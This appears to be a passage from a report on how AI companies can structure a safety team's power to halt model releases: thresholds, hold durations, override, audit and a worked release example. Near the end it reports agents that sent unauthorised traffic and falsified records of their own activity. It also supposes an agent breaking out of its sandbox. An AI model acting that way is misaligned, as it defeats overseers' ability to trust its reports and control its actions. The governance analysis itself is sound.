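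A company can write such a list so that nothing ever qualifies, as Rosenbacke and colleagues warn. It can also keep a model off the list by calling its use research. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current laws draw the line between exempt research and regulated deployment so unclearly that systems in daily use inside a company can escape regulation entirely. A board could avoid this by defining deployment by a model's actual use and access. For example, any model that more than 100 employees use, or that can act on live systems, would count as deployed whatever its developers call it. Lawyers or auditors should settle doubtful cases, not the developers or the safety team.

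*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader power to halt the use or transfer of research when there is a credible risk that someone will turn it into a weapon. It also proposes that the communities most exposed to military use lead the design. This would bring in people whom AI companies rarely consult, but it would also draw the veto holder into arguments about defence policy, where opponents could most easily accuse one group of imposing its outlook. A company could leave defence contracts to the full board and keep the veto for dangers that its staff can test.

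A closed list of harms would still miss cases like the GPT-4o update, where testers had doubts that fitted no category. A board could let the safety team hold a release for three days over an unlisted harm, up to twice a year. The team would then have to save these holds for cases it takes seriously, and a mistaken one would delay a release by only three days.

### Who holds it, and who can remove them

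*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies a risk management model that most listed companies use. The managers who build and sell a product are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff support and challenge those managers, and internal auditors check everyone's work and report to the board. Because the staff who challenge managers do not make the decisions in this model, a safety team that can block a launch takes on part of the managers' role and needs someone else to check its work.

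Schuett also advises against making technical safety, ethics or policy teams the official challengers, because they rarely see risk management as their job. His advice implies that a risk officer or a board committee should hold the veto and use the safety team's tests. He admits he found no good study of whether the model reduces risk. Critics of the model say it gives a false sense of security, since "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". They also say the challengers may see only what product managers choose to show them.

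Management has less control over a veto when its holder is more independent. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes an internal team that reports on each model and an independent board that decides whether the company may use it internally. The board could consist of outside experts, although the company would still appoint them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and put a supervisor inside each lab, paid from a fund to which all participating labs contribute. The supervisor could stop work and would not report to the chief executive, and the lab could not dismiss them. The researchers would judge any such arrangement by who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They concede that even this supervisor would depend on the lab for information, and that there is no final answer to who supervises the supervisor.

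An insider learns of problems sooner than an outsider and doesn't need confidential information to leave the company. A board can give both a role by letting the safety lead start a short hold and requiring a committee of independent directors to extend it. To keep management from picking someone agreeable, the committee should appoint the safety lead for a fixed term and give written reasons for any early removal.

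### How much evidence a stop needs

The board can work out how sure a reviewer should be from the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose a harmful release is *k* times as bad as losing a good one, and that a hold costs a fraction *c* of a good release's value. If the probability that the release is harmful is *p*, stopping it is worthwhile when *p* × *k* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means:

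*p* > *c*/(*k* + *c*)

If *k* is 4, a permanent block (*c* = 1) is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 20%. For a model that stays current for a year, the threshold falls to about 6% for a three-month delay and about 1% for a 14-day hold. These thresholds apply only if the delay is long enough to fix the problem or show that there isn't one. Otherwise the company loses the time and then releases the same model.

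A reasoned suspicion can be enough to justify a veto for the first two weeks, but extending it should require test results. Requiring test results from the start would prevent vetoes based on personal taste, but it would also exclude warnings about dangers that are hard to test, which leaders already find easiest to dismiss. Most companies would also have few set limits to compare the results with. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies, and none scored above 10% for setting numerical limits on how often safeguards may fail.

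Whoever vetoes a release should explain why in writing and name the test result that would lift the hold. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a system safe should likewise say what would show it to be unsafe. They point to medical trials, where researchers define success in advance so that nobody can change the standard afterwards. A written standard protects developers from reviewers who keep asking for one more test, and it protects reviewers from executives who decide late in the process that the standard was too high.

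### How long it lasts

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a time limit on each stage of a dispute as it moves from a senior person at the lab to the board and then to an outside body. A short limit is almost enough to answer the displacement objection, because few rivals can match a new model within two weeks.

But some dangers take longer than 14 days to understand. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Four consecutive 14-day holds, starting at the first sighting, would have expired by then. Outside help is slow too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) estimates that even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks. It also cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so one such audit could take up half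 the time between releases.

The rule has to say what happens to a hold when time runs out. This default determines whether reviewers have to make a case for extending the hold before the deadline or management has to make a case for ending it. The better default depends on whether the company can undo a mistake. For a model that the company runs on its own computers, the hold should lapse unless the committee extends it. For a model whose weights the company plans to publish, the hold should continue until the committee decides, and the committee should have its own deadline so that it can't block a release by failing to meet. The safety lead should not be able to renew a hold on the same evidence in either case.

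### Who can override it, and who finds out

A veto that the chief executive can override alone is only advice, but if nobody can override it, one person's mistake could block a model. Letting a majority of the independent committee override it is a reasonable compromise, with the full board above the committee. Requiring a unanimous vote would guard better against commercial pressure, but it would also let any one director keep a good model off the market.

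Rosenbacke and colleagues want every important decision recorded before anyone acts on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, and who decided. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. Only the supervisor would see objectors' names, so that junior staff could speak safely, but the record would name anyone who overrode a warning. They warn that a company could log objections after the decision, which would make it look as if it had listened when the objections came too late to change anything.

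Companies in the United States have no obvious place to report an override. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI doesn't say who may order a company to halt a deployment, and it declines to authorise compulsory clearance before release (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). A company that has signed the EU's code could add its overrides to the safety report it already files with the Commission.

Elsewhere, the nearest substitute is an internal auditor who reports to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that a risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, while the head of audit tells them how far to trust that account. Gomez and colleagues say auditors could check release decisions and override controls, among other things, and rate this kind of audit as the cheapest and least disruptive. They admit that it can miss technical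 failures. The credit agency Equifax had documented its security procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed flaws it knew about.

Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues compared, seven scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A board that sends overrides of the safety team's veto to an outsider should therefore put that promise in the contract.

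### How reviewers answer for delay

Blaming reviewers only for harm makes them timid, but punishing them for mistaken stops would make them approve too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend reviewing how people made a decision, given what they knew at the time, rather than how it turned out. They note that judging surgeons by their patients' death rates encourages them to refuse the sickest patients. They also cite Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and may not be punished for it.

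A safety lead needs that protection too, but it means they lose nothing personally by stopping a launch. The board can correct for this without changing anyone's pay. Every stop should come with an estimate of what customers will lose by waiting, and the people who investigate accidents should also investigate long delays.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want labs to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking falls behind, developers start on the next model before anyone has resolved the problems in the last, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "review debt". They expect companies to manipulate both figures once the figures matter, and they acknowledge that the time a review takes may not reflect its quality.

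Better checking will take some time, however carefully the company records it. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in that work and added weeks or months. He argues the delay could have been in the company's interest. When Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration in 2023, Google's parent company lost about 9% of its market value, or $100 billion.

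### One release under three rules

A hypothetical company is about to launch a coding agent that runs on the company's computers. On day 0, the planned launch date, final tests show that the agent completes 6 of 10 simulated break-ins, and the company's threshold for dangerous cyber ability is 5. A model above the threshold needs a filter that attackers get past in at most 2 of 50 attempts, but testers get past the current filter in 9. Engineers expect to fix it in 12 days, and they do.

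On day 6, a rival releases a model of similar ability. Outside testers get past its filter in 12 of 50 attempts.

Under an advisory role, the safety lead recommends a 14-day delay and the chief executive agrees. After the rival's launch, sales staff report that customers are leaving, and the chief executive releases the agent on day 7 with the old filter. For five days, the public can use an agent that fails the company's own standard, and nobody has to write down why. He may still have been right, because by then a determined criminal could already use the rival's product, which has a weaker filter.

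With an unlimited veto, the safety lead stops the launch, and nobody can make her reconsider when the rival ships. The repaired filter passes on day 12, but she knows people will blame her for any break-in, so she asks for an outside review. The review takes six weeks, and the agent launches on day 54. By the replacement-lag formula, a 54-day delay with a 6-day lag reduces misuse only if the rival allows less than about 1.1 times as much misuse as the lab's agent. This rival allows about 1.3 times as much, so the delay does not reduce misuse. A 12-day delay would have.

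Under a time-limited veto, she also stops the launch, but only for 14 days. Her written notice states that the hold ends when no more than 2 of 50 attempts succeed. The rival's launch gives management the right to an early appeal, which the independent committee hears on day 8. Management argues that the hold now protects nobody. She replies that the repair is four days away and that many attackers will use whichever tool they already know. On day 9, the committee partly overrides her. It allows sales to customers whose identity the company has checked, and keeps the hold for everyone else until the filter passes. The directors record their reasons and send them to the auditor.

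| | Advisory role | Unlimited veto | Time-limited veto with recorded override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Day 7 | Day 54 | Day 12 (checked customers from day 9) |
| Days on public sale with the weak filter | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of a one-year useful life lost | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Who made the final decision | Chief executive | Safety lead | Independent directors |
| Written reasons | None required | None required | Both sides' reasons, sent to the auditor |

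The example favors the time-limited veto because the engineers could fix the fault quickly. If the repair had taken twelve weeks, the committee would have had to choose between a weak filter and a long delay, a hard choice under any procedure. A patient chief executive could also have waited until day 12 without a veto.

If the agent had instead broken out of its sandbox during testing, the rival's launch would have been irrelevant, and the committee should have rejected the appeal.

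### Warning signs

A board can track whether the veto is failing with a few figures, preferably ones that the auditor collects.

| Measure | How to count it | Reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Share of releases stopped | Stops divided by releases reviewed, for each level of risk | No stops over several years, or a rising share when the models are no more dangerous |
| Median days to decide | Days from complete file to decision, with developers' time counted separately | Reviews last longer than the company's usual lead over its rivals |
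| Overrides | Overrides divided by stops, with names and reasons | The committee overrides most stops, or management never appeals |
| Stops later judged wrong | An outside panel re-examines every stop and a sample of approvals a year later | Most mistakes go the same way |
| Inputs altered to avoid review | Compare first and final test results, and count models that score just below a threshold | Scores cluster below the threshold, or "research" models have many users |

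The share of releases stopped is the easiest figure to misread. If a lab reviewed eight major releases a year and its reviewers stopped 15% on average, they would still stop none in about one year out of four. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that frequent stops can mean either alert reviewers or careless work earlier on. They would rather count the decisions that changed after an objection, before a stop was necessary.

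Short holds make it easier to judge whether a stop was wrong, because the company can see what the extra tests found and what happened after release. The panel should first judge each stop from the original file, before learning the outcome.

Altered inputs are harder to detect. Berg could account for the altered mortgage applications only because the bank had kept the original entries. A lab should likewise log every test run, including those its staff abandon. A system separate from the model being tested has to write the log, because OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own activity during the July incident.

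DORA suggests asking staff whether they know how to get a change approved and expect a timely answer. Developers who say no may be avoiding review because they find it confusing, which a company can fix with clearer instructions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop as a mere claim until someone has used or tested it. If a year passes without a stop, the board can hold an unannounced drill and time how long the launch team takes to halt a rollout. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual audit frequent enough for decision rights, which change slowly, but they add an immediate review if the company releases a model without the required sign-off.
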